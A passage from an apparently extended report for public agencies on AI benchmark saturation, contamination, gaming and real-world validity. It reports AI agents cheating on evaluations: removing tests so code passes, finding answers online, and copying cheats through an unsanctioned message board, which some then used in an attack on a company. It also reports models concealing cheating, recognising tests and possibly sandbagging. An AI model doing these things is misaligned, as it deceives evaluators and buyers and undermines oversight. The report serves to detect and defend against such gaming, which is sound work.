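An index near 1 means chance could easily explain the gap. The researchers calculated the standard error as if a test of n items had only √n, so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. By this method, the five models in CAISI's July table give an index of 0.84 for SMT 2025 and 0.003 for the hacking puzzles. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high.

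"Nearly half" is a rough figure. When the researchers used the actual number of items, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category, out of five. The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the top of the scale, so scores on some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated below it.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula includes the number of items.

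Private tests were as saturated as public ones in the study. It included only four private tests, so this is weak evidence, but the result makes sense. Keeping a test private can stop models from memorising the answers, but they can still get better at the task. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a set of ARC-AGI-3 games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Benchmarks written by experts held up better in the study, but the leading models have since nearly solved the first two versions of one of them, ARC-AGI.

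### What an agency loses

A threshold no longer separates models once they all pass it. If a law written in July 2026 had required extra checks on any model scoring above 60% on ExploitBench, it would have covered none of the models in CAISI's table. By September it would have covered the highest-scoring models, and weaker ones would probably follow. The regulator would then have more and more models to examine and couldn't tell from their scores which to examine first.

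A saturated test can also hide a jump in ability. If GPT-6 Astra's successor could break into software that no earlier model could, it would still score 100% on ExploitBench. An official who followed only that score would conclude that progress had stopped.

A rule that names a specific test can stay in force after the test stops being useful. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built by Scale AI, as a substitute for SWE-bench Verified. Scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An agency that had written SWE-bench Pro into a three-year contract in March would have been left with a discredited test by the summer, and its vendors would still have had a reason to tune their models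 for it.

The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI announced this audit as it released a new model. Developers have an interest in which tests stay in use, but five engineers independently reviewed each task that the company's software had flagged. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from project histories.

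### What can an agency do about it?

#### Write harder items

Harder items separate models' scores again, but they take a lot of work to write and check. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro came from real software projects, whose programmers had often settled the details in long discussions that the model never sees. OpenAI's software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review, and engineers judged 249 of those broken. If each review took an hour, reviewing every flagged task five times would take one person about 36 working weeks. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new tasks specifically for testing models.

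Evaluators can also keep building tests from new material. OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from software flaws discovered between June and August 2026, which makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra had seen them in training. New items aren't necessarily harder, though, so this does more to keep test items out of training data than to stop models from reaching the top of the scale.

An agency should include some items that no current model can solve. These items add almost nothing to a comparison of today's models, because the variance of a pass/fail score, p(1 − p), is as small at a 3% success rate as at 97%. But they delay the date when the benchmark has to be replaced. The delay may be only a few months, judging by ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench.

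#### Use a scale without a fixed top

UK AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. This scale has no maximum, but someone has to keep supplying longer tasks and paying people to do them for comparison. With that length doubling every 4.7 months, a test built around two-hour tasks would need 32-hour tasks after about 19 months. Timing three experts on each of 20 such tasks would take 1,920 hours, or about a year of one person's work.

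Counting steps helps less if the number of steps is fixed. The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, has 32 steps, and the best American models were already nearing the end in July.

Evaluators can also measure efficiency once models can solve every task. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and a later model could use fewer still. Efficiency is useful to a buyer if it saves time or money, but a model that needs half as many moves in a game may not save either.

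Judges can also compare two models' answers directly. This scale has no top, because judges can always prefer a better answer. However, a win shows only that one answer was better than the other, and both may be unacceptable.

#### Link the old test to the new one

When evaluators replace a test, they can preserve the record of progress by placing the old and new tests on one scale, as CAISI does. This requires running the new test on older models, which developers may have withdrawn, so agencies should do it while both tests are still useful.

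Leaked test answers can distort the link between an old test and a new one. If the models that take both tests have memorized some answers to the old one, their scores on it will be too high, and the calculation will overestimate the new test's difficulty. It will then overrate later models that take only the new test. Keller and colleagues still list combining the results of different evaluations and measuring improvement over time among the open questions.

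#### Choose the items as the test proceeds

In an adaptive test, a program picks each item based on the answers so far, aiming for items that the model has about a 50% chance of solving. A strong model soon gets difficult items, so little testing time is spent on easy ones. Stanford AIMS Lab cites research in which decisions based on 50 well-chosen questions per benchmark were about as accurate as those based on the full tests.

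Adaptive testing saves money only after a large initial expense, because evaluators first need results from other models to estimate each item's difficulty. It doesn't help if a model can solve every item in the collection. Strong models will also keep getting the same few hard items, which makes a leak of those items more damaging. In procurement, a losing bidder may object that its model faced different questions from the winner's. The agency could defend the result, but a fixed test is easier to explain.

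#### Plan the test's retirement

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's creators decide in advance when to revise, expand or retire it. ARC Prize set a target of 85% for its ARC-AGI-2 competition. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed this target in the 2026 results, which ended the competition format.

An agency could stop using a test to compare frontier models when the top five are statistically indistinguishable in two successive rounds. Requiring two rounds reduces the risk of acting on a coincidence. The agency should run the old and new tests together for at least one round, which costs more but provides the data needed to link them. A law or contract can then refer to the current test on an official list, with a notice period so that vendors know which version applies to them.

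Retiring a test early also interrupts the record and forces everyone to learn a new one, and developers may press for the removal of any test on which they do badly. A published rule for retiring tests makes that pressure easier to resist. CAISI's continued use of SWE-bench Verified after February is defensible on these grounds, since the test still separated the models in July. However, its faults mean that small gaps near the top deserve little weight.

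For most agencies, the best combination is a retirement rule and a set of items that vary widely in difficulty, including some that current models can't solve. Adaptive testing and long timed tasks suit a national testing centre with its own staff better than a department that buys one system every few years.

### When saturation is harmless

Saturation can be welcome when a buyer only needs a model to meet a minimum standard. If an office wants a model to copy dates from forms and all six models on offer score at least 99% on a sound test, the office can choose on price, speed and security. Akhtar and colleagues likewise argue that benchmark saturation is good news when it reflects real mastery. If the high scores come from leaked test items, they don't show that any of the models meets the standard.

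A saturated test may still be good enough for checking cheaper models. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October.

Saturated tests are also useful for finding faults in an installation. When a correctly installed model should score 97%, a score of 85% is a clear sign that something is wrong. CAISI's installation checks, described earlier, used GPQA-Diamond in this way.

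Saturation matters to a buyer whose minimum standard is close to perfection. If an agency sends 100,000 letters a year, a model that gets 98% of them right will produce 2,000 faulty letters, while one that gets 99.8% right will produce 200. On a 50-item test, the worse model would still get a perfect score more than a third of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The agency would need a much longer test to tell the two apart, though its items could all be easy.

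## How are scores gamed, and how can an agency tell?

A model can get a high score without the ability the test is meant to measure. Its developer may have trained it on the answers or published only the flattering results, or the model may find a shortcut during the test. A score can also be too low if the model recognises the test and holds back. An agency needs a separate check for each of these problems, since keeping test items secret does not stop a model from fooling the grader.

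### What developers do before the test

#### Training contamination

Developers train language models on text from much of the public internet, including benchmarks, so training contamination can occur without any dishonesty. A developer may filter out exact copies of the test items but miss a translation, a forum thread about the answers or, for software tests, a later version of the program with the bug fixed.

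If a model has memorised a share c of the items and can solve a share a of the rest, then:

score = c + (1 − c) × a

A model that can solve 60% of a benchmark's problems without having seen them scores 68% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. This contamination also makes the gap between models look smaller. A model that can solve 80% scores 84% if it has memorised the same fifth, so a true gap of 20 points looks like 16.

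Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they look for signs of contamination in the results. They can write new items that resemble the old ones and see how far the score falls, which is how researchers found the problem with GSM8K. They can also look for successes that are hard to explain by skill. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible tasks, which would add about six points to a score on that 500-task test. Contamination could have inflated the score by less than that, if the model guessed what some of the checks required, or by more, if it also remembered repairs to fair tasks that it would otherwise have failed.

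#### A lead of 7 points or 34?

CAISI ran four models on two software tests for its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. One test, SWE-bench Verified, is public. CAISI built the other, PortBench, and has not published its tasks. It describes PortBench as held-out and uncontaminated.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
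| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 points on the public test and by 34 on the held-out one. The wider gap is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained its model on the public test, because the score of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, dropped slightly further than DeepSeek's, and the four models finished in the same order on both tests. CAISI doesn't name contamination as the cause.

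One rival explanation is that SWE-bench Verified squeezes the models' scores together. Any percentage scale does this near the top, but that effect alone doesn't explain the contrast here. GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 1.5 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's on SWE-bench Verified and about 4.5 times on PortBench, though the second figure is rough because PortBench gives partial credit. Faulty tasks squeeze the scores further. If 90% were the highest score a model could honestly reach on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio of odds on the sound tasks would be about 2. If no model could solve any of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit implies are flawed, the ratio would be about 4. Squeezing could therefore explain anything from a small part of the contrast to most of it. Contamination that affected all four models equally would also squeeze the scores.

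The tests may also measure different skills. In SWE-bench Verified, the model repairs an existing program, while in PortBench it rewrites a whole command-line tool in another programming language. Longer tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 93%. They would complete a three-step task 94% and 80% of the time, but a 12-step task 78% and 42% of the time. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming jobs, similarly argues that existing tests ignore how later work depends on earlier work.

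Contamination alone also doesn't easily explain results on other subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is consistent with contamination, but it trailed by 39 on hacking puzzles that developers could have seen, because CAISI took them from an existing university platform.

The contrast is a good reason to trust PortBench more than SWE-bench Verified, but only weak evidence that DeepSeek's model had memorised answers. New repair tasks, based on faults that programmers reported after all four models had finished training, would help settle the question. If DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on them than on the old tasks while GPT-5.5 did about the same, contamination or tuning would be the likely explanation. If both models did about as well on the new tasks as on the old ones, the skill that PortBench requires would explain the difference.

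#### Practising for the format

A developer can tune a model to a test without using any of the test's questions. For example, it might write 50,000 multiple-choice science questions in the style of GPQA and train the model on those. The model will learn some science, but it will also learn techniques for picking the one right answer out of four.

Evaluators can look for tuning to a test's format by changing the format and keeping the content. They can remove the answer options, reorder them or ask for the answer in a different form. A lower score in the new format does not prove tuning. For example, GLM-5.2 did worse at mathematics without Z.ai's prompt, but a good prompt can also bring out real ability.

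#### Choosing which results to report

A developer can mislead readers with scores that are all accurate. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the gap between them varies from benchmark to benchmark with a standard deviation of five points. If one developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes only the nine where its model compares best with the other, its model will appear to lead by about four points on average.

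Reporting only the best of several runs has a similar effect. The erratic model from the section on precision, which has a 90% chance of solving each of 198 items, would score about 93% on the best of ten runs. Nobody could detect this from the published figure, because 93% is a plausible result.

DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed American models by six months less on the tests its developer chose than on the tests CAISI chose. That difference is too large to come from lucky runs, and probably arose because the two organisations chose to test different abilities.

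Choosing tests in advance prevents selective reporting only if someone other than the vendor chooses them. An agency can name the tests in its request for bids, ask vendors for every run they made, and rerun a sample of those runs itself. Vendors can still hide runs, so the agency should rely on its own results when they differ from a vendor's.

#### Tests that developers never see

Keeping the test items secret removes the easiest way to tune a model to a test. NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme in July to offer tests with secret items as a public service. Data providers give NIST a dataset that others can't obtain and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models. NIST tests every model on the same data, scores them all the same way, and publishes each model's name, score and margin of uncertainty. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both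 data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not classified.

An agency could benefit most by providing data. A benefits office, for example, could submit past cases and learn how leading models handle them without building its own testing system. NIST eventually wants to make its system secure enough to accept agencies' controlled operational data. For now it accepts very few new tests, and it chooses them partly by how easily they fit into the programme.

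AITE is also still very small. It began with three tests and the results of one model. All three tests involve image analysis, and they cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. It hopes to have hundreds of tests, which might support some wider conclusions, but an office that wants to buy a chatbot can't learn much from the first three.

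Secret test items become less secret each time a model runs on its developer's computers. Even a developer that never sees a question can keep the luckiest of ten versions if it is allowed to submit them all and see each result. It could also use low scores on genomics to decide what to train the model on. An agency that runs its own held-out test can host the model where possible, limit the number of submissions and replace some of the items each year.

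Secrecy also makes errors in the answer key harder to find, but letting more people check the key makes a leak more likely. The sensible compromise is to have a few outside specialists review the key confidentially, and to publish the items once they are no longer in use.

Selective reporting is still possible in AITE because participation is voluntary, and a developer that expects to do badly can stay away. An agency could prevent this by requiring bidders to take part.

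### What models do during the test

An agent can search the web, read files and run programs, so it may find a shortcut that the test's designers overlooked. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old evaluation records for such cases in late 2025. They define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators have implemented it, in a way that invalidates the result. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

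Models can cheat on an evaluation in two ways. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough of a hacking puzzle. Unlike training contamination, this happens during the run, so it can spoil even a test written after the model finished training. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. For example, CVE-Bench requires an attack that uses a particular software flaw, but its scoring program checks only the effect on the target computer. Several models produced the effect without using the flaw.

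#### How CAISI searched its records

CAISI had far too many transcripts for its staff to read, so it gave each one to several language models to review, as described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. The models also received a list of known cheats for that benchmark, examples of what did and didn't count as cheating, and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the tool reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case in which cheating had succeeded.

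| Benchmark | Type of cheating | What the models did | Share of records, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | Looked up newer versions of the software | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | Removed checks or wrote code to fit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Grader gaming | Disabled the target without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

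The percentages are lower bounds because people checked only the cases the tool flagged, and it may have missed others. They are also averages over several models. CAISI found that all the successful grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, which passed five of 498 tasks that way. This raised its score by one percentage point and left the other four models' scores unchanged, so gaming that is rare on average can still distort a comparison between models.

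On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks, and repairing those tasks would probably prevent much of the gaming. Failed attempts to game a task were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, for instance, every model tried at least once to guess an answer, but guessing never worked.

#### Higher figures from 2026

Later studies report much more cheating, but they don't all count the same thing.

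| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, late 2025 | Successful cheats, as a share of all records | 0.1–4.8%, at least |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Attempts to cheat, as a share of each model's runs | 7.8–14.1% |
| Kouremetis, July 2026 | Passes that involved cheating, as a share of all passes | 37.1% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Runs with cheating on ordinary tasks, by model | 0.8–62.8% |

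*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The study compares this 37.1% with CAISI's 0.3% for Cybench, which exaggerates the contrast because CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, including failures. As a share of all runs, the study's figure is 15.4%, still about 50 times as high as CAISI's.

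Better models may explain part of this difference. Only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newer models in CAISI's records, found Cybench answers online. Kouremetis also audited each transcript, so he probably missed fewer cases. With only 23 tasks, a different selection could have given a very different figure.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside a task's scope or against its rules as a cheating attempt, whether or not it works. All the models it tested made such attempts. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. UK AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training methods matter more. The attempts did not necessarily inflate UK AISI's published scores, because its staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing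 and know of no cheat that they missed.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers ordinary work rather than hacking puzzles. It uses private items and averages the results of 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. At the other extreme, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

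These rates measure propensity, not ability. A model with a high rate may do harm at work, and a buyer has reason to check its scores on other agent tests more closely. A low rate is less informative about those scores, since a model may behave differently in a hacking puzzle than in an office.

#### One model, three very different results

Cheating can make a result almost useless even after evaluators detect it. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person needs. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold.

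If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the estimate is about 11 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the long tasks that matter most are left with no data. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

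Counting a cheat as a failure is fair when comparing vendors, because a tool that fakes its work is no use to the buyer. In a security assessment, though, it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had been available. Discarding those attempts doesn't solve the problem, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task, though an agency with a deadline may not have time.

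#### Cheats that spread from agent to agent

Evaluators often run many agents at once, and a cheat can spread if the agents see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

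Labeling a cheat "rejected" did surprisingly little to deter agents, and most copied it anyway. The habit also carried over to new problems. When the record in front of them was empty, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

In a similar case in July 2026, outside any planned experiment, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Greenblatt (2026), a co-author of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined a resulting attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

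Sharing also makes the results less statistically reliable, because 100 agents that copy the same cheat provide little more information than one. Evaluators should delete shared files and messages between runs and check that sandboxes are isolated from each other.

#### What stops cheating, and what it costs

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating. Four models appeared to cheat more with added instructions, though chance could explain some of those increases because each model tried each task only once under each set of instructions.

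Evaluators also can't rely on a model to report its own cheating. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works isn't enough either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

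Closing loopholes is more dependable. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre now runs its coding evaluations without internet access and limits access in its hacking evaluations to software installation and certain approved websites. It also recommends removing files that give away answers, preventing agents from editing anything that affects their score, and adding scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about. For example, a hidden test with different numbers will expose code that works only for the numbers in the visible tests.

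Such restrictions can make a test less realistic. UK AISI has left internet access on in some tests because a real attacker would have it. That access also caused problems, which bear on who should run such tests. The choice is easier for a buyer. If staff will use the model with web search, the test should allow it too and use questions whose answers nobody has published.

Badly written rules can also distort results. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench barred models from looking up more details of the software flaw they were meant to exploit, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the software's source code. A model that followed the instructions could therefore score lower than one that ignored them. CAISI now spells out what is allowed and warns that an attempt will fail if it doesn't exploit the intended flaw. It suggests enforcing such rules by reading transcripts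 or having a second language model mark violations as failures.

Two evaluators can also get different scores because their rules differ. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's instructions didn't specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference only by reading transcripts the others had posted. An agency comparing scores from two sources should first ask whether each evaluator allowed internet access.

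### What if a model knows it is being tested?

Many tests are easy to recognise because the company in the story doesn't exist, the files are suspiciously tidy and the task has one clear answer. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. In an experiment UK AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox worked out which organisation was running it, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history, despite some countermeasures. Even specialists therefore find it difficult to make a test that a capable agent can't recognise.

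#### How awareness biases a score

Awareness does the most obvious damage to propensity evaluations, because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. In the simplest case:

measured rate = s × (rate when aware) + (1 − s) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model breaks the rules 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2.8%. If it mistakes 5% of real work for a test, the rate in use will be about 9.6%, more than three times as high. These numbers are invented, but they show that running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error and would only make evaluators more confident in the 2.8%.

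A model that recognises that it is being tested may score higher by trying harder or cheating. It may also score lower on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could even train a model to sandbag if a high score would bring extra legal duties, so sandbagging is a greater worry for a regulator than for a buyer. METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol concern cheating and concealment. They show that the model had some of the awareness that sandbagging would require, but not that it sandbagged.

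#### How far can evaluators detect it?

In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of an auditing game that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. In an auditing game, one team tries to find out which of another team's models are hiding something. The game is useful because the organisers know the right answer, whereas nobody knows whether an ordinary model that scores badly is sandbagging.

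Evaluators can present the same problem once as an obvious exam and once as everyday work. If the score changes, the presentation affects performance, and they should find out why. If it doesn't, the model may perform the same whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

Evaluators can also compare a model's results with each item's difficulty. A model that solves hard items but fails many easy ones deserves a closer look, but this pattern is only a hint, because newer models often do worse than older ones on some tasks for innocent reasons. If evaluators have enough access, they can briefly train a copy of the model on a few correct solutions. A sudden large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability, though it may also mean that the model had misunderstood the required format.

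None of these checks can prove that a model did its best. METR describes a similar limit in detecting bad behaviour more generally. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misconduct somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had caught and reported it, and any worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR would be more worried if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to hide it. It says a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, and that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to do so.

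Given this argument, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker could mean either that OpenAI has largely fixed the problem or that the model has become better at recognising tests. The first explanation seems at least as likely, because developers have strong reasons to stop their products from cheating on customers' work. But the tracker alone isn't enough to tell which is right. Records from actual use could help, since a model that behaves well only when it detects a test is more likely to cheat there.

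Most agencies can't carry out this kind of investigation, but they can ask whether the developer or a government institute looked for awareness and underperformance, what access the testers had, and what they found. If nobody looked, a low score on a dangerous ability shouldn't count as evidence of safety.

### When a contract depends on the score

Developers gain almost nothing from an extra point on an obscure benchmark, but if that point decides a $50 million contract, they have good reason to pay people to write thousands of practice questions or to test version after version until one does well. An agency should expect vendors to do everything its rules allow. PYMNTS reports that AITE aims to reduce the risk that developers will tune their models to known benchmarks, but developers will put the same effort into AITE's tests if agencies start buying based on its leaderboard.

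Some defences get weaker as the stakes rise. Secret items are hard to protect if an agency uses them for years and every vendor wants them. Instructions not to cheat work only if the model follows them, and self-reported scores rely on the vendor's cooperation. Pre-commitment can also give vendors a target if the agency announces the exact benchmarks. An agency can reduce this risk by announcing the subjects, weights and scoring rules in advance but keeping the items secret.

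New test items that the agency uses only once are much harder to game. They work best when the agency draws them from its own recent cases. A vendor can still prepare, but the main way to prepare for a random sample of real benefits questions is to make the model better at answering benefits questions, which also helps the agency.

The agency should also run the final test itself and keep the full transcripts. Hidden scoring checks and transcript review remain useful when vendors try to game the test, because vendors don't control them. They take more work than reading a leaderboard, so a small office might use public scores to narrow 12 products to three and run these checks only on those.

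An agency can also reduce what a vendor gains from an inflated score. The contract can let the agency retest after purchase with new items of similar difficulty, and withdraw if the score is significantly lower. If each test has 400 independent items and the first score is about 80%, chance alone would rarely produce a drop of six percentage points.

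## Do benchmark scores predict performance in real use?

Benchmark scores predict real performance only loosely. Even a score that nobody has gamed comes from tidy test items under controlled conditions. Checking whether it holds outside those conditions (its external validity) means comparing it with what happens when people use the system. Few researchers have done this, but the results so far suggest that scores are most likely to mislead when a member of the public has to describe a problem and act on the answer.

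### One model, two medical trials

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a trial of medical advice. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, and 1,298 British adults had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or to join a control group that could use any source.

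When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. Some users left out important symptoms, and some didn't take up the model's correct suggestions.

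Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. Tests like *Public Benefits Bench*, in which a language model plays the claimant, may have the same weakness as the simulated patients, because the model will probably answer follow-up questions more clearly than a worried person would.

GPT-4o, one of the three models in that trial, did better in a network of 15 clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on 39,849 visits there. The model read clinicians' notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reported recoveries didn't differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, helped to run the study.

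The model's medical knowledge was useful in Nairobi because trained staff supplied the facts and could judge the advice. A calculation shows how much the steps before and after a chatbot's answer can matter. Suppose a claimant gives a chatbot all the relevant facts 70% of the time, the chatbot answers correctly 95% of the time when it has those facts, and the claimant acts correctly on a right answer 70% of the time. If all three steps are necessary, the claimant gets the right result about 47% of the time (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.7). Raising the chatbot's accuracy to 99% would add about two percentage points, while better intake questions that got all the facts 90% of the time would add about 13.

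### Benefits staff and programmers

In the experiment described earlier, Los Angeles caseworkers did better with a more accurate chatbot. An office with similar staff and questions therefore has some reason to expect a more accurate tool to help more.

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. An agency therefore can't rely on asking its staff whether a tool saves time.

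Those tools are now far out of date. METR's later data pointed towards a speed-up, but the estimate was unreliable because some programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The more lasting problem is that SWE-bench Verified counts a solution as successful if it passes automatic checks of whether the code works. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project, and METR found that they would reject about half of the passing solutions.

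### Building a test around the job

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) is a draft method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft in August and took comments until 6 October. An assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, tests a system using "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure.

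*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the four stages. The right-hand column is an invented example of how a benefits office might apply them to a chatbot for caseworkers.

| Stage | What a benefits office might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Decide that the chatbot must reduce wrong decisions without slowing caseworkers down |
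| Define and construct | Choose what to measure (errors, time, missed warnings) and build a test from 100 past cases |
| Apply and measure | Have caseworkers decide half the cases with the chatbot and half without it |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Compare the results, then ask which kinds of case the test left out |

An ordinary benchmark would cover only part of the third stage. According to Marks, NIST's draft warns that a system tuned to a benchmark may not do well in the real world, and recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including real-world testing.

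Marks, a risk consultant, praises NIST for not prescribing a standard list of tests, because organisations can become good at completing an assessment without assessing the right risk. But without a standard list, two agencies that follow the framework may end up with results that nobody can compare, and an agency that has already decided to buy can design an easy test. Writing down the passing score before the third stage would make that harder.

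#### Australia's summarising test

In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, tested whether a language model could summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Amazon Web Services ran the trial and, after comparing several models, chose Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

ASIC staff and the model summarised the same five submissions from similar instructions. The instructions reflected what the regulator needed, including every mention of ASIC, any recommendations and page references. Assessors, who didn't know that a model had written some of the summaries, gave the human ones 81% of the available marks and the model's 47%. The model was particularly weak at finding references to ASIC and putting them in context, and assessors thought its summaries could create extra work because staff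 would have to go back to the originals.

Five documents are too few for a precise estimate, and Llama 2 is obsolete, so the 47% shouldn't influence a purchase today. The design is still worth copying because it used the agency's real documents, a human baseline and blind marking. ASIC could test a current model on the same submissions in an afternoon, but it would also need some new ones, since the old ones are public and may be in the model's training data.

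### Adding people to the test

NIST (2025) ran a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications based on language models, and NIST tested them in three harmless scenarios that stood in for more serious ones. A chatbot that had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot represented systems that hold private or dangerous information. A meal planner represented the risks of personalised advice, and a travel planner represented systems that confidently state falsehoods.

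Each scenario had three levels of testing. In model testing, the application answered a short fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for as long as they liked to plan a meal or trip, or to learn about a series, and then filled in a questionnaire. An application could break a rule by revealing forbidden information or by withholding permitted information, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything.

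Seven trained annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. NIST combined these with the testers' answers into a score from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The table shows the three examples NIST published. NIST warns against comparing applications, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
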